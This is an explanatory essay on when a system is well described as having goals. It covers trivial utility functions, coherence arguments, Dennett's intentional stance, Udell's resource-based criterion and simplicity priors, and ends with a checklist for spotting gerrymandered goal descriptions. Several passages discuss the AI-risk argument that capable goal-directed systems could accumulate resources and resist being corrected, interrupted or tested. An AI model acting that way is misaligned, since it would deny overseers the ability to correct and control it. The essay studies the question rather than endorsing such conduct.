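# When a system is well described as having goals, and how to detect gerrymandered descriptions

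## Why almost any behaviour can be described as serving a goal

People often explain behaviour by pointing to goals. A cat sits by the skirting board because it wants the mouse behind it, a firm cuts prices because it wants market share, and a thermostat, in a manner of speaking, runs the boiler because it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. Such explanations appear in philosophy, economics, biology and artificial intelligence research, and they all face the same difficulty, which is that anyone free to choose the goal can find one that fits any behaviour, even a stone's.

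If a system really pursues a goal, an observer can expect it to look for another route when somebody blocks the first, and to keep pursuing the goal in situations where nobody has yet observed it. If the goal only redescribes what the system has already done, there is no basis for either expectation. Anyone judging an animal, a firm or a language model therefore needs to know when saying that it has a goal is informative, and it helps to understand first why it often isn't.

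### The basic terms

A system's *policy* is the rule for how its behaviour depends on its situation. In the usual technical definition, given in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a policy takes the system's *history*, which is everything it has done and observed so far, and returns a probability for each possible next action. A thermostat's policy, for example, is "heat on below 20 degrees, off otherwise". An observer sometimes knows the policy from the system's design, but more often has to infer it.

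A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system supposedly prefers. For example, a warm room might get 1 and a cold one 0. When outcomes are uncertain, *expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the example of a bet with an even chance of 100 or 0, whose expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. A system that maximises expected utility would choose that bet over a guaranteed 40, but not over a guaranteed 60.

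A *revealed preference* is a ranking that an observer infers from what a system chooses when alternatives are available. A shopper who takes apples when equally cheap pears lie next to them reveals a preference for apples. (If the shop had no pears, the purchase reveals nothing about pears.)

A *goal description* explains a system's behaviour as choosing what serves a stated goal, given what the system can detect. A *rival description* explains the same behaviour without mentioning a goal. For a thermostat, "it acts to keep the room at 20 degrees" is a goal description, and "a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a circuit" is a rival description.

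### Two utility functions that fit anything

Suppose a robot can either twitch or keep still in each of three seconds, which allows eight possible sequences, and it twitches, keeps still, then twitches again. We can define a utility function that assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other seven. The robot gets the highest possible score, so formally it is a perfect maximiser of this function. If it had behaved differently, a function that assigned the 1 to that other sequence would have fitted equally well.

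The history version of this argument uses a utility function U(h) that equals 1 if h is the history that occurred and 0 for every other history. A rock sitting motionless on a hillside maximises this function, because its actual history is the one that scores 1. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez states the argument in terms of effects, noting that every object in the universe perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any other consequences it might have had.

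The history version uses only what actually happened. Suppose two robots twitch identically all day, but if kicked, one would freeze and the other would roll away. If nobody kicks them, the history version gives both the same utility function. One might therefore hope that the trick fails once an observer knows what a system would do in circumstances that never arose.

A utility function can be constructed to fit everything a system would do, not only what it has done. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) sets out the construction, noting that others had used it before. Let U(h, a) = 1 if the system's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The system then collects 1 at every step, and any policy that departs from its own collects less. Suppose a lamp shows red or green and the system presses left or right in response. Four fixed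 rules are possible (always left, always right, left on red only, left on green only), and each has its own utility function that it alone maximises. So even if an observer knows everything the system would do, including when it is disturbed, calling it a maximiser rules out none of the four rules.

The argument needs small changes in two cases. If a system can end its own run early, departing from the policy once might give it extra steps and therefore extra points, so it must score nothing from the first departure onwards. If a policy is partly random, every action that the policy might take scores 1. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains the matching result that in reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, every policy is optimal for some reward function.

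An even simpler function gives every outcome the same number. No behaviour is then a mistake, because no outcome is better than any other. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) discusses this case as part of the problem of inferring a system's rewards from its behaviour. Researchers on that problem have known from the outset that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward.

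A *trivial utility function* is one that somebody builds after the fact to give the highest score to whatever the system did, or one that rates everything equally. Such functions have legitimate uses. For example, Leike and colleagues reward membership in a set of acceptable histories to prove that, if acceptable behaviour is possible at all, some reward function exists whose optimal policies produce it. This works as an existence proof, but the same construction gives no evidence about a particular system's goals, because it would have been available whatever the system had done.

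### Why theorems about rational choice leave the gap open

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences obey a short list of axioms has a utility function and acts to maximise its expected value. A family of related results, called coherence arguments, concerns what an agent loses by breaking the axioms. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and any fruit to none. This person will pay a little to swap an apple for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and a little more again to swap the pear for an apple. They end up with the apple they started with and less money.

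No utility function could fit this behaviour only if the last apple counts as the same outcome as the first. If the person cares about whole histories, "an apple after trying the other fruit" is a different outcome from "an apple", and the person may prefer it. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that ordinary life is full of such loops. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home ends up where she started with less money, and nobody thinks her preferences are inconsistent.

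*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the formal reason. When outcomes are whole histories, two different actions never lead to the same outcome, because each history includes the action that produced it. An observer can show that a system's choices are circular only if the same option comes up twice, which never happens when outcomes are defined this way. Shah therefore finds the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem "not very interesting" when outcomes are histories of the universe. The theorem constrains behaviour more when outcomes are states of the world at a moment, but then one has to explain why a system's preferences should concern momentary states at all.

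### Shah's argument

Shah was replying to a chain of reasoning about advanced artificial intelligence. A very capable system, so the reasoning goes, will not make choices that predictably cost it something it values. It will therefore obey the axioms, so it will maximise expected utility, so it will pursue some goal, with all the dangers that a powerful system with a slightly wrong goal would bring. Fernandez condenses Shah's reply into two premises and a conclusion:

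1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function.
2. Some behaviour is not goal-directed.
3. So the fact that a system's behaviour maximises some utility function does not imply that the behaviour is goal-directed.

The policy version proves premise 1. Shah supports premise 2 with three examples: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly filled-in table. Each maximises a trivial utility function, and no trader can exploit it.

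Shah thinks these systems can't be dismissed as merely stupid. An agent could contain machinery that predicts the world very accurately but has no effect on which actions it takes. Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but an argument that relies on this makes an assumption about what people build, so it no longer rests on rationality alone.

Premise 2 is the weaker of the two, since Shah relies on intuition to decide what counts as goal-directed. An opponent could insist that the twitching robot does have a goal, namely to twitch in just that way. A step that Grace adds when she restates Shah's argument shows the problem with this reply. Not all behaviour threatens humanity, so a concept of goal-directedness that fits all behaviour cannot imply a threat. The same reasoning applies to anything else someone might hope to infer from "it has a goal", such as persistence, resourcefulness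 or resistance to interruption, because rocks would also have goals in this sense.

The argument blocks one inference, but it gives no reason to think that any particular system lacks goals or that goal-directed systems are rare. Shah expects a system that maximises the expected value of an *explicitly represented* utility function to usually behave in a goal-directed way, because a function that somebody has written down must be fairly simple. In the comments on Grace's essay, Shah later added that the old reasoning works if we assume that the system cares about things and that those things are probably simple, but in Shah's view this already assumes that the system has goals.

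### Fernandez's reply: ask which description predicts best

Fernandez accepts all this but thinks it leaves out an important connection. The fact that someone can model a system as a maximiser means nothing, but it means a lot if doing so is a good idea. Fernandez proposes that a system seems goal-directed to an observer when the observer can best predict it by modelling it as a maximiser with some particular utility function and beliefs.

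One program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world, work out what would follow from every possible movement, score each result with the trivial utility function, and print the highest-scoring movement, which is "twitch". The second program is longer and no more accurate, and its author needed to know about the twitching in advance to write the utility function. Assigning a goal to a chess program, however, does help people predict it. Few people could predict its next move by working through its code on paper, but a decent player can make a rough prediction by asking what would help it win.

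"Best" here can mean either requiring the least time and effort, which depends on the observer, or being the shortest program that predicts the behaviour, which depends on the programming language, though only up to an additive constant. Shah replied that the criterion lets in too much. Many people with no technical training use their laptops best by treating them as if they had goals, yet these people have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world.

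That objection is much stronger against the first meaning than against the second. The laptop's owner describes it as having a goal because she lacks the good alternative description that an engineer has. Outperforming an uninformed alternative therefore does little to support a goal description, and anyone who applies Fernandez's criterion also has to work on developing a good alternative.

### Grace's reply: possible is not the same as likely

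Grace objects to Shah's argument because it relies on logical implication. A consideration can matter a great deal without ruling out any behaviour, if it makes some behaviours more probable than others. Every sequence of twitches is compatible with maximising something, but this shows only that each sequence has a probability above zero, which Grace says tells us very little.

Her second point is that an outsider's ability to rationalise behaviour does not make the system consistent. She supposes that the twitching creature, which she calls Alex, has actual internal preferences that the twitches do not serve. If Alex can notice the mismatch and correct it, Alex will start to behave differently, no matter how well the trivial utility function fitted the old behaviour.

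A more lifelike case is a shopping assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. Some utility function ranks that exact sequence highest. But if the assistant acts because it likes gym access, better memberships and money, and the strength of each preference shifts from one comparison to the next, it has a reason to change, probably by trading those same things off at steady rates. Grace doubts that it would come to value the odd sequence for its own sake. On her account, pressure towards consistency would therefore tend to make systems that already have something like preferences more recognisably goal-directed.

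Nobody knows how strong the pressure to become consistent is, and humans have been inconsistent for a very long time. An AI Impacts page written primarily by Grace lists four conditions for the pressure to have any effect: the system can detect the inconsistency, the likely losses are large enough to matter to it, the prospect of loss actually moves it to become consistent, and it can change its own preferences. An outside party with power over the system, such as its maker, might change them instead.

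Richard Ngo, commenting on Grace's essay, raised a difficulty that more probability theory would not solve. Grace's argument depends on preferences that exist inside the system and differ from whatever an observer infers from its behaviour. She does not say what these preferences are, and a footnote suggests that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again defines preferences by behaviour. Ngo compares expected utility to health points in a video game. One can prove theorems about health points, and they are clearly related to health, but a doctor who designed an artificial liver to maximise health points would go badly wrong.

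Ngo seems right that the claim about inner preferences still needs support. Grace's best support for it is an example of two parked cars. In one, a couple are happily sitting together; in the other, a couple cannot agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but an observer could tell them apart by looking inside, or by waiting, since the second car will presumably drive off once the couple agree. Similarly, judging an actual system requires evidence about its internal structure or its behaviour in other circumstances. A longer record of the same car sitting parked would not distinguish the two cases.

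Shah and Grace ended up disagreeing less than their titles suggest. Grace distinguished a system that *weakly* has goals, meaning that some drive towards something at least sometimes affects its decisions, from one that *strongly* has goals and pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She defended the step from weakly to strongly having goals. Shah agreed that the argument for that step makes sense, without vouching for its strength, and objected to the earlier step, from "intelligent" to "weakly has goals".

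### The intentional stance and the lectern

Daniel Dennett had run into the same problem decades earlier, when he asked what it takes to have beliefs and desires. His *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. We can take the *physical stance* and work out its behaviour from its material make-up and the laws of physics. We can take the *design stance*, ignoring the materials and assuming that the system will do what its designer meant it to do, as people do when they trust an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Or we can take the *intentional stance* and treat the system as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

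The intentional stance works on people nearly all the time. It also works on mammals, chess computers and, to a limited extent, thermostats. Dennett concludes that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in quantity this way is a believer in the full sense, and that there is no further fact about whether it "really" believes anything.

Dennett tests whether that definition excludes anything by applying it to the lectern in front of him. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. The prediction is right every time, so if accurate prediction were enough to make something a believer, the lectern would be one, and so would everything else.

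Dennett answers that the stance doesn't help the audience predict anything they couldn't already predict. Everybody already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and Dennett had "tailored the beliefs and desires to fit in a quite unprincipled way". Fernandez makes essentially the same complaint about the twitching robot, but adds program length. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett for AI safety researchers, takes from him the advice to stop debating whether a system "is" an agent and to ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one. Dennett returned in his essay "Real Patterns" to the further problem of whether the answer then varies with the observer.

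Moving an object can show that its supposed goal was tailored to fit its behaviour. Suppose someone says that a lectern stays still because it wants to stay at the centre of the world, and we slide it two metres to the left. An agent with that goal would try to get back if it noticed the move, but the lectern stays where we put it. Someone could still defend the description by saying that the lectern wants to be wherever it happens to be. This revised goal is consistent with the result of any push, but it adds nothing to what friction and the lectern's weight already predicted.

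### Gerrymandered descriptions

The rescued description of the lectern is a *gerrymandered description*, one that fits only because somebody artificially grouped objects, outcomes or parts of a system to make it fit. The word comes from electoral politics, where a party draws a district's boundary around the voters it needs. "Wherever it happens to be" groups the middle of the room, a spot two metres to the left and any future resting place into a single target, though all these places have in common is that the lectern is there when the describer looks. The history version of the trivial utility function is the extreme case, because it sorts all possible histories into what happened and everything else.

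The artificial grouping can enter in two places. One is *what the goal is about*. Suppose a dog comes home with a stick, a glove and half a brick. Someone who coins the word "glorp" for sticks, gloves and half-bricks can say that the dog collects glorps, and this fits everything it has brought home so far. If the dog brings home a shoe tomorrow, they can widen the definition to include shoes.

The other choice is *which parts of the world count as the system*. Suppose thousands of leaves float down a stream and some wash up on the left bank. If we pick out those leaves afterwards and call them a flock, the flock seems to have had the goal of reaching the left bank, since every member got there despite the eddies, each by a different route. The target is a natural one, and the description is gerrymandered only because we chose the members by where they ended up.

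Banning only trivial utility functions would not rule out the descriptions of the dog and the leaves, because "collect glorps" and "reach the left bank" have the same form as ordinary goals. The test must also limit which groupings a describer may use. David Udell proposes doing this by looking for consistency over simple patterns and nearby resources. But if the limits are too strict, an animal with real but unfamiliar goals would be classed with the lectern as having none. The open question is which restrictions make "it has goals" an informative claim.

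## The proposal that goals show in consistency over simple patterns and nearby resources

David Udell proposed one set of restrictions in "Consequentialists: One-Way Pattern Traps", a January 2023 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. Udell thinks we should call something an agent when its behaviour is consistent with respect to simple patterns and nearby resources. A *resource* is something useful for a wide range of goals, such as energy or money, whose amounts can be added together. If a system looks consistent only when we divide its surroundings into strange objects defined for that purpose, Udell takes this as a sign that it isn't an agent.

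The essay sets out Udell's understanding of the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who believes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has much wider implications than most people think. "Consequentialist" in the title means "agent" and does not refer to the ethical theory of consequentialism.

### Cats, reflexes and a hundred-dollar bill

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows trivial utility functions, so Udell suggests weighting utility functions by simplicity and calling something an agent to the extent that the simple ones predict its behaviour. This is close to Fernandez's proposal, but Udell says more about what a simple goal looks like and why living things tend to have one.

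He imagines a cat in whose brain each small patch of neurons fires independently of distant patches. The cat is having a seizure or something like it. Its front right leg and back left leg no longer move in step, so it can't walk across a room, let alone catch a mouse. When we see another cat stalking mice, we can infer that the parts of its brain are working together, because random firing almost never produces a hunt.

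Udell then imagines simple creatures with randomly chosen reflexes. One reflex might make a creature eat a blue fruit when it sees one, another might make it hide the fruit, and another might make it run away. Most combinations achieve nothing. For example, an animal that puts things in its mouth and also spits out anything in its mouth will go hungry. If staying alive takes calories, the survivors will mostly be creatures whose reflexes work together to bring calories in. The best hunters will be those that value calories at the same rate across all their reflexes, so that they chase prey only when the meal is likely to provide at least as many calories as the chase uses.

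In this argument, a twitchy animal wastes energy on an average day and has less left when it needs to run. Unlike the usual coherence arguments, this one doesn't need a trader who exploits the inconsistent animal. Udell points out that animals didn't evolve in a world full of such opponents.

Udell's definition of an agent has two parts: a set of reflexes that together keep taking in resources, and an inventory, meaning some place where the resources stay put more reliably than chance would predict. (He compares the edge of the inventory to a cell membrane.)

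A rock shows neither sign of having goals. If we put a hundred-dollar bill on it, the rock does not respond, and we can take the bill back whenever we like, though almost any agent could use the money. If we still insist that the rock consistently values something, Udell says, it must value things like "the steps in the dance of being an ordinary rock". Nobody would pick out those steps as objects unless they had already decided to describe the rock as an agent.

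A cat would also leave the banknote alone, so Udell's example is a poor general test. A fairer test would offer each system things that its kind can use, such as food and warmth for a cat or electricity for a robot. The rock would still differ from these systems, since it has no reflexes that respond to any of those things.

### How much simplicity can do

Udell doesn't say exactly how to measure simplicity, but he thinks this is tolerable because respected theories have similar gaps. Bayesian reasoning, for example, starts from a *prior*, the probabilities someone holds before seeing the evidence. With a bad enough prior, no evidence will lead to the truth, but people who use Bayesian methods rarely worry about this because reasonable priors are easy to find.

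His other comparison is with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. It gives every program that could have produced the data so far a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. The lengths depend on the programming language. Udell quotes *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021), in which one speaker worries that a crackpot could choose a language in which the simplest hypothesis has Canada invading the United States. The other speaker answers that no method can stop people from making mistakes, but a good one makes the mistakes easier to see. The crackpot has to defend an enormously complicated language. In the same way, anyone who says that a rock has a simple goal has to defend a vocabulary in which the steps of a rock's dance are basic terms.

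This is good practical advice, but the comparison makes Udell's proposal look safer than it is. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains that Solomonoff predictors using different languages come to agree as data accumulate, although the approximations a real computer could run don't always do so. Even the ideal predictors come to agree only on predictions. Two goal descriptions can predict the same behaviour in every situation, and then more data will never make two observers agree if they started out favouring different ones.

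A simplicity weighting can work for prediction but fail for agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions using this kind of weighting. Changing the language adds only a constant number of errors for a predictor, but an unlucky choice can make AIXI nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy as long as it expects a tolerable reward from doing so, and never finds out that it was wrong. They also studied a measure of intelligence that scores a policy by its success across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. They showed that the choice of language can bring any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The simplicity-weighted standard Udell wants to use to rate systems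 is more like this measure than like prediction.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, attack the use of simplicity more directly. They treat a person's policy π as the product of a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour, well or badly. An observer who knows π perfectly still has to work out which p and R produced it. At least three unhelpful answers are always available:

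- The person wants nothing (R is zero everywhere), and the planner outputs π whatever the reward.
- The person wants only to take the actions that π takes, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This R is the trivial utility function from Shah's argument.
- The person wants to avoid the actions that π takes, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

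Each answer takes only a few bits more to write down than π itself, so each is among the shortest available. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that any pair (p, R) has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the planner and the reward are both reversed. A cat that wants mice and hunts well behaves exactly like a cat that wants to avoid mice and is perfectly bad at it, so watching the cat in more environments wouldn't show which description is right.

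One critic replied that this argument proves too much. A physicist could also describe the universe with empty initial conditions and a single law that says "and then everything happens as it did", yet simplicity still seems to work well in physics. The critic adds that a person's real wants and real planner might together be the shortest way to generate the policy, in which case the unhelpful answers would be slightly longer than the true one. This is a fair point about the three answers in the list, since all of them are built out of the policy. It is much weaker against the mirror image, because a difference of a few bits is a poor reason to believe that cats like mice. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add some assumption about wants or planning that doesn't come from the behaviour. Udell adds two, that the system pursues its goals rather than their opposites and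 that agents generally have a use for resources.

Udell needs the assumption about resources even to argue that the rock isn't an agent. A simplicity weighting gives almost no weight to a utility function that lists a thousand arbitrary yes-or-no movements, because it takes about a thousand bits to write. But the rock's behavior fits a very short goal, "lie still", which is probably shorter than "catch mice" and predicts the rock almost perfectly. Udell says that no simple utility function predicts a rock well, which is wrong if "simple" means "short". In a footnote he explains that by simplicity he means behaving coherently with respect to both simple patterns and resources. The rock's failure to use resources such as the banknote therefore counts against its agency, but the length of its goal doesn't.

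### Whether the definition goes round in a circle

If resources are whatever agents find useful, and agents are whatever gathers resources, neither definition helps us identify either one. By this standard, a drain that gathers leaves could count as an agent, just as a person who collects bottle tops does. Udell recognizes this problem, writing that different agents value different things, so it would be unenlightening to define agents as traps for whatever they happen to value.

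He answers that some patterns in the world bring influence over many others, regardless of who is describing them. Control of high-tech manufacturing also brings the ability to survive in harsh places or send probes to Jupiter, while a distinctive style of interpretative dance brings little else. If one system accumulates factories and another accumulates dance steps, the first will mostly determine what the future looks like.

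This breaks the circle because we can count what a thing makes possible without knowing what anybody wants. A charged battery can light a lamp, turn a motor or warm a room, and a flat one can't do any of these. But the count depends on what the system can do. An acorn opens up several possibilities for a squirrel and almost none for a laptop. A judge therefore has to list the resources for a particular kind of system, and should do so before looking at what the system collects. Otherwise the judge can expand the list to fit whatever the system collects, as with the definition of "glorp".

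A definition based only on accumulation still includes too many things. A mountain lake collects water and reliably holds it high enough to drive turbines, so it stores energy that many agents would like to have. Read literally, Udell's definition comes close to making the lake an agent, unless the word "reflexes" excludes it. The definition also doesn't fit goals that involve spending well, since a charity that gives away every pound it raises has a goal but no growing inventory.

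Udell's example of a hunting animal suggests a fix for both cases. What a system gives up, and what it gets in return, is better evidence of a goal than the size of its stock. The animal uses calories now for the prospect of more later, and doesn't hunt when that prospect is poor. A lake never gives up water to get more water. The charity may well pass this test, if it pays for fundraising only when the fundraising brings in more than it costs.

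### The energy-function objection

The main objection in the comments on Udell's essay concerns *transformers*, the type of neural network behind most language models. An *energy function* gives a number to each possible state of a system, and a process minimises it by moving to states with lower numbers. The negative of an energy function has the form of a utility function. The commenter suspected that for any transformer one could write a reasonably concise energy function, about as complex as the network's weights, that the network minimises when it runs. This function would predict the network's behaviour, but it would describe weights and activations (the numbers inside the network), not what the characters in the network's text want or how agent-like they are.

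The commenter was right in one sense. If the network turns input x into output f(x), we can define the energy of any output y as (y − f(x))², which is smallest when y = f(x). This is the trivial utility function again, and Udell could dismiss it because it is slightly longer than the network it describes. The commenter expected this reply and suggested that approximate energy functions could be shorter than the full policy and just as uninformative.

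Researchers had already begun to study when less trivial energy functions exist. In *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022) looked for an energy function whose downhill steps would match a transformer's computation, and only partly overcame some of the obstacles. *YuriiFormer* (2026) interprets the two main kinds of layer as steps on different energies. One energy covers interactions between tokens (the small pieces of text the network processes), and the other applies to each token separately.

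Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* that an attention layer's update can be exactly one downhill step on a fairly compact energy function. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, normally use four separate weight matrices, and the result holds when two of these are copies of the other two. A similar restriction works for the layers that process tokens separately. Ordinary transformers don't obey these restrictions, but Xu and colleagues trained models of a few hundred million parameters that did, and these models could match the performance of standard ones. Each layer still has its own energy function. For a single function to cover the whole computation, every layer would need the same weights, as *NRGPT* (2025) points out when presenting such a model.

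So the commenter's guess holds exactly for some networks that work about as well as ordinary ones, and loosely for others. These results also show why such functions are little evidence of goals. The match between layer and energy follows from algebra, so it holds whatever the weights are. A network with random weights, which outputs gibberish, takes downhill steps on its energy function just as a trained one does. The *power* of a test is the chance that behaviour without the supposed goal would fail it, and testing whether a network minimises an energy function of this form has no power. The function also stays the same when the same network writes as a kindly doctor after one prompt and as a swindler after another.

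Udell agreed with most of this. He accepted that one could accurately model a powerful AI's network as minimising an energy function. He thought human brains might be similar, and that some tidy theory in an alien mathematical vocabulary might predict every movement. He said he models people as gathering prestige, money and attractiveness because those are the concepts he has, and that he would switch entirely to the alien concepts if he had them and could use them in practice.

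The objection succeeds against simplicity alone. A function can be compact, predict well and have the form of a utility function without describing anything we would call a goal. But the objection doesn't refute the part about resources, since an energy function over activations doesn't mention resources, and a network with random weights controlling a robot wouldn't keep its battery charged. Udell defends that part badly, though. If we describe systems in terms of resources only because we lack better concepts, then whether something is an agent seems to depend on the observer's vocabulary. He could have said instead that the two descriptions serve different purposes. We can use the energy function to calculate the next output, and the resource description to state what many different outputs have in common, such as that they all end with a charged battery.

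### Whether consistency in one area carries over to others

Udell also wants his criterion to support predictions. He contrasts two versions of the American office that issues driving licences. In the familiar version, clerks follow the rulebook and send people home for bringing the wrong form. In the other, the staff do whatever gets the job done, and over the years become expert at trading favours and getting round other departments. If each office got an incompetent manager, Udell expects that the rule-followers would obey and the skilled operators would push the manager aside, because staff who handle so many other resources well would probably handle this problem too.

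The same commenter doubted this. He said that an office that never helps the public could still unite against a hostile manager, while a helpful, flexible one might fail to. He added that if accumulating power goes with the kind of thinking Udell describes, top politicians should show a lot of it, but they don't seem especially consistent in their beliefs or competent across many fields. Udell replied that he had meant the office only as an illustration. He conceded that his model "takes a hit" on politicians, and suggested that people may have evolved to deceive themselves about their political motives, but admitted that he had invented this explanation after the fact. He thought business leaders fit the model better.

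If a system handles one resource consistently, there is some reason to expect it to handle similar resources consistently too, but anyone who wants to claim broader consistency should test other areas separately.

### Other proposed restrictions

A literature review by Shimi, Campolo and Collman collected what earlier writers expected of a goal-directed system and turned it into five tests for any definition:

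- The definition must not count every utility function as a goal.
- The more goal-directed a system is, the more a goal description should improve on mechanical explanations of its behaviour.
- More goal-directed systems should adapt better when their environment changes.
- They should pursue goals over longer timescales.
- They should make faster progress towards their goals, though they need only a minimum of ability to reach them in the end.

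The reviewers don't endorse all of these. They note that the requirement about timescales comes almost entirely from AI safety research, and that Dennett has no such condition. Udell's proposal does well on the first test, because it excludes objects contrived to fit, and on the last, because it penalises wasted calories. It does less to address how a system behaves when its surroundings change. Shah wanted a definition that would help in understanding the risks of AI. Commenting on a draft, he objected that explaining systems by their goals may capture what people mean by "goal" without helping much with that.

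One definition in the review, by Vanessa Kosoy, makes the comparison between goal and behaviour exact. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program for x, and D is the number of bits needed to specify the system's starting beliefs. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some starting beliefs and utility function U, every policy π′ that scores as well as π satisfies K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D + g. This means that any program that performs as well as the system must be at least g bits longer than the description of the system's goal and beliefs.

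This definition gives trivial utility functions low scores. The policy π always scores as well as itself, so g can never exceed K(π) − K(U) − D. A trivial utility function takes about as many bits as the policy it copies, which leaves g near zero. A rock's whole policy takes only a few bits, so no choice of goal can give it a high score. Kosoy's definition thus excludes the rock without mentioning resources, because it measures how much a short goal requires of the behaviour instead of how short the goal is. However, nobody can compute K in general, so a judge can only estimate it.

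The informal LessWrong post *What do people mean when they say…* (September 2025) asks what would make one system more of a utility maximiser than another, and rejects several common answers. "Getting what you want" is circular unless we can say what wanting is. Simplicity seems irrelevant, since a person who maximises the value of their coins is no more or less rational than one who maximises the coins' total size. Counting how many of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms a system violates gives few differences of degree, because there are only four. Measuring the resources a system loses through violations also fails, because if we can choose any utility function, we can always say that the system *spent* the resources on something it liked.

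The questioner prefers to require both that the system's preferences stay the same over time and that they not flip in response to tiny, seemingly arbitrary changes. Stability over time is not enough alone, because a chess program's utility function could still be a lookup table that lists the program's preferred move in every position.

One reply shows that requiring stability over time also excludes too much. The questioner had described someone who prefers a red apple in odd hours and a green one in even hours, and who could therefore lose money to a trader. The replier pointed out that people buy food when hungry and not when full, and take the train to work in the morning and home in the evening, without anyone cheating them. His own choice of fruit depended on what he had eaten recently. His preference wasn't about types of fruit, so asking which fruit he preferred was the wrong question.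 A judge should therefore look for a stable rule behind changing choices, such as seeking variety or avoiding hunger, before calling them unstable, and should accept the rule only if it also predicts later choices.

A larger gap in both restrictions is that a rock passes them, since it does the same thing at every hour and small disturbances make no difference to it. Stability and robustness help to tell a consistent agent from an erratic one, but something else has to establish that there is an agent at all. Udell's appeal to resources can do this. So can the test in *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, which says that an AI wants something "in the behaviorist sense" if it keeps turning back towards a target whatever obstacles it meets. The mountain lake also fails this test, because if we divert the stream that feeds it, the lake does nothing to find another.

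A critic of that essay warned against inferring too much when a system passes the test. If an AI works around obstacles to X only when a prompt asks for X, a different prompt gives it a different goal, and it has shown no tendency to resist being tested or corrected. So an evaluator should also record who can change the goal and how easily.

### A checklist

With these repairs, someone judging a particular system could apply Udell's criterion as follows.

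1. Write down the goal in ordinary terms that people already used before anyone observed this system. If it needs a new word like "glorp", be suspicious.
2. Compare the length of the goal with the length of the behaviour it explains. A short goal that accounts for a lot of varied behaviour is good evidence. A short goal that accounts for "it lay still" is not.
3. List the resources that a system of this kind could use, before looking at what it collects. Then put several of them within reach and see whether its behaviour changes.
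4. Check whether its parts work together. Look for one reflex that undoes another, and for resources that it gives up without getting anything that serves the goal.
5. Repeat the observations at another time and with small, irrelevant changes. If its choices differ, look for a stable rule that explains the difference, and test the rule on new choices.
6. Count the exceptions. "It tries to win at Go" is a good description of a strong Go program, and "it tries to win, except that it acts as if cyclic patterns were unbeatable" is a slightly worse one. Each further exception makes the goal description weaker.

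## Deciding what the goal may be about

Before judging whether a robot vacuum cleaner pursues a goal, we have to decide what the goal may be about. The goal might be a clean floor when the machine stops. It might be to suck up as much dust as possible, in which case the machine would do well to empty its dustbox onto the floor and start again. Or it might be to move in a certain way, such as in straight lines and without touching the curtains.

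Deciding what the goal may be about determines when two situations count as the same outcome. This matters because a system's choices can conflict only if the same outcomes come up more than once. Outcomes recur often when the list of them is short ("clean floor", "dirty floor"), but never when each outcome is a whole history, in which case a trivial utility function always fits. Anyone judging whether a system has goals needs a list between these extremes and a reason for choosing it.

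### Grue

In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented colour word, "grue", to show that evidence alone can't tell us which categories to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* defines a thing as grue if it is green and was observed before a certain time t, or if it is blue and was not observed before t. If t is midnight next New Year's Eve, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the second claim implies that emeralds first dug up the following January will be blue.

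The date in grue's definition doesn't show that grue is artificial, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. Suppose "bleen" covers blue things observed before t and green things not observed before t. People who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need a date to define "green", which to them means "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen".

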